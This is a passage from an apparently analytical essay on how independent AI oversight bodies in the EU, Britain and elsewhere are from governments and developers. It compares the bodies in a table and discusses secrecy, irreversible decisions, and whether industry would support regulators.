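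The EU treaties forbid European commissioners to take instructions from any government, and no national election can replace them. The European Parliament can dismiss them all, but only by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of its members. A new government in Paris or Berlin therefore can't control the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. However, the Commission has other aims that could weaken its oversight of AI, including building up a European AI industry and keeping good trade relations with the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

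In November 2025, fifteen months after the AI Act came into force, the European Commission proposed amending it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal would postpone the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to dates as late as August 2028. It would also move some supervision from national authorities to the AI Office, including supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model. Article 70's sentence on independence would stay the same, but power over the largest developers would move from national authorities, which the law at least requires to be independent, to an office that is not independent of its political leaders.

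The table compares the bodies. "Developer" means a company that builds advanced models.

| Body | Legal basis | Who appoints and dismisses the head | Money | Power to compel or stop a developer | Consent needed for abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain | None in statute | The government, with no statutory limits | Department's budget | None | Ministers |
| AI Safety Institute, Canada | None in statute | The government, with no statutory limits | Department's budget | None | Ministers |
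| AI Safety Institute, Australia | None in statute | The government, with no statutory limits | Department's budget | None | Ministers |
| Bundesnetzagentur, Germany | Federal statute and AI Act; 2026 bill for its AI role | Government, on an advisory council's proposal; dismissal for an important reason | Federal budget | Over AI systems, but not general-purpose models | Parliament, usually a coalition; EU law requires a replacement |
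| National Cybersecurity Agency, Italy | National statute and AI Act | Prime minister, after cabinet discussion | State budget | Over AI systems, but not general-purpose models | Parliament; EU law requires a replacement |
| AI Office, EU | Commission decision and AI Act | Commission | EU budget | The Commission can demand access, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines | Commission for the office; European Parliament and member states for the powers |

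The last two columns are related to some extent. The three institutes that ministers can close on their own also cannot give orders to developers. A government that wants a body able to stop a developer has to legislate, which gives the body at least some protection. None of the six has a levy like the invented Grid Commission's, so each depends on a budget that politicians set every year or every few years.

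### The state as customer and developer

The British government wants AI for its own use, whereas a minister's only stake in an electricity regulator's decisions is keeping bills low. The Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 that it would expand two pilots in which advanced AI had helped to find and fix over a thousand weaknesses in government systems. It added that the AI Security Institute was testing the latest models. One department now promotes AI across the civil service, depends on it for defence against hackers, and employs the people who would have to say that a model was too dangerous to use.

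The EU's 1997 telecoms directive dealt with a milder version of this problem by separating regulation from ownership. Britain has no such rule for AI. The EU's AI Act has one only for some uses, and the Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European defence ministry built an AGI system for its own forces, neither the AI Office nor the national authority could inspect it under the Act.

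The conflict would get worse if AGI gave a government a large military or economic advantage. An oversight body might then have to stop a project that the prime minister considered vital to the country's security. This is speculation, but the ordinary protections look weak in such a case. A fixed term protects a regulator's head from dismissal but does little to help inspectors gain access to a military laboratory.

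There is still a case for keeping the experts close. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them, though the directors were highly uncertain about this. The prime minister read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. An independent regulator would have found it harder to get such attention so quickly.

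### What the public can see

The letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office. No statute gives the institute a right to publish a warning against ministers' wishes, so a prime minister who found the letter inconvenient could probably have kept it private, at least for a while.

Keeping an AI tester's findings secret removes a protection that helped other agencies. When Adenauer attacked Germany's central bank in the 1950s, voters knew what the interest rate was and could take the bank's side. It is not possible for voters to support an AI tester in this way if they don't know what it found. There are good reasons for the secrecy, because much of the evidence concerns ways to break into computers or make weapons.

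Companies also keep information secret. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but MPs cannot judge them without seeing the evidence. A regulator with legal access could see it, though it might not be free to share it.

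Byrne's committee recommends compulsory incident reporting, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and better protection for whistleblowers. Burnham has suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. These experts would see more than visitors do, but they might come to depend on the company for access and their next job, so it would matter who employed them and who could recall them.

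Secrecy also makes interference harder to detect. If a telecoms regulator drops an investigation into a company, the company's competitors notice, but if an AI institute stops testing for one kind of risk because ministers find the results awkward, perhaps only its staff will know. A legislative committee that could hear secret evidence would help, provided the governing party did not control it.

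### Decisions that outlast a government

A new majority can restore an electricity regulator that its predecessor abolished, and the harm in the meantime is mostly high prices or lost investment. But some decisions about AI cannot be reversed. The business committee notes that "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, are difficult to control after release. A later government could tighten the rules on such models but could not recall copies already downloaded.

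This weakens the restraint between rival parties in de Figueiredo's model, in which a party holds back if the compromise is worth at least 1 − d(1 − p). Here d is the weight the party gives the next period and p is its chance of holding office.

Suppose that each period also brings a chance q of an irreversible event, after which past restraint no longer affects what either party gets. The future then counts for d(1 − q) instead of d, and the threshold becomes

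1 − d(1 − q)(1 − p).

With d = 0.9 and even odds, the threshold is 0.55 if q is zero, 0.64 if q is 20 per cent and about 0.78 if q is 50 per cent. The values of q are invented, and de Figueiredo did not apply the model to AI. But the more a party believes this term will decide the matter, the less it has to gain from sparing an agency that is in its way.

The speed of AI development also changes whom the agency needs protection from. In Moe's account, the politicians who create an agency want to bind their successors, and the danger is several years away. If AGI arrives within one term, the most dangerous government may be the one that set up the oversight body. Wanting to constrain its opponents gives that government no reason to constrain itself, so it would need another reason, such as reassuring its voters or persuading other countries to accept similar limits.

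Courts are too slow to fill this gap in protection. The rulings on Jóri and the Spanish regulators came years after they had lost their posts. An oversight body facing the release of an AI system next month would need an order that takes effect immediately and stays in force during judicial review.

The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, although a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. In Britain, the business committee lists the lack of controls on training and on companies' internal use of unreleased models among the gaps in the country's framework. A company that used an AGI system only for its own research might do something irreversible before it had a product that could be recalled.

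### Whether AI companies would defend a regulator

Britain's utility regulators had some protection because ministers needed more money from investors, who could not move their pipes and cables elsewhere. AI developers are in a stronger position than those investors. The business committee points out that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's legal reach. Unlike electricity networks, these firms can also decline to offer their product in a country whose rules they dislike, the threat Reynolds described.

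AI developers also want something different from a regulator than network companies do. A network company gains from a steady price cap because it can then borrow cheaply against its future income. An AGI oversight body matters most when it blocks something a developer wants to do, which is also when the developer would prefer to be without it. Stable rules still have some value to developers because they make planning easier. But a company may want a stable rule and not care whether the body that enforces it is independent, as British utility investors showed when governments reorganised their regulators.

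Burnham, however, told MPs that people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed because they too were worried about the speed of development. A company in that position may fear that its rivals will overtake it if it slows down alone, so it would benefit from an enforcer that stopped everyone at once. Its support would last only as long as the enforcer could reach those rivals, and a British or Canadian body on its own could not reach most of them. Support would probably also weaken once one company thought it was far enough ahead to win.

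Data centres are the AI industry's closest equivalent to a utility's pipes and cables. An owner can't move one abroad, so it has reason to worry about sudden changes in electricity prices, planning rules or tax. But the owner often rents out the computers inside, and would gain little from an oversight body that told its largest customer to switch them off.

A more reliable ally might be an industry that the regulation creates. The business committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the testing and checking of AI systems for a fee. If the law required developers to have their safety claims verified, the firms verifying them would lose their business if it were repealed, so they would lobby to keep it. But they would also depend on developers for their fees, as auditors depend on the companies they audit, so they might defend the requirement while checking too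 leniently.
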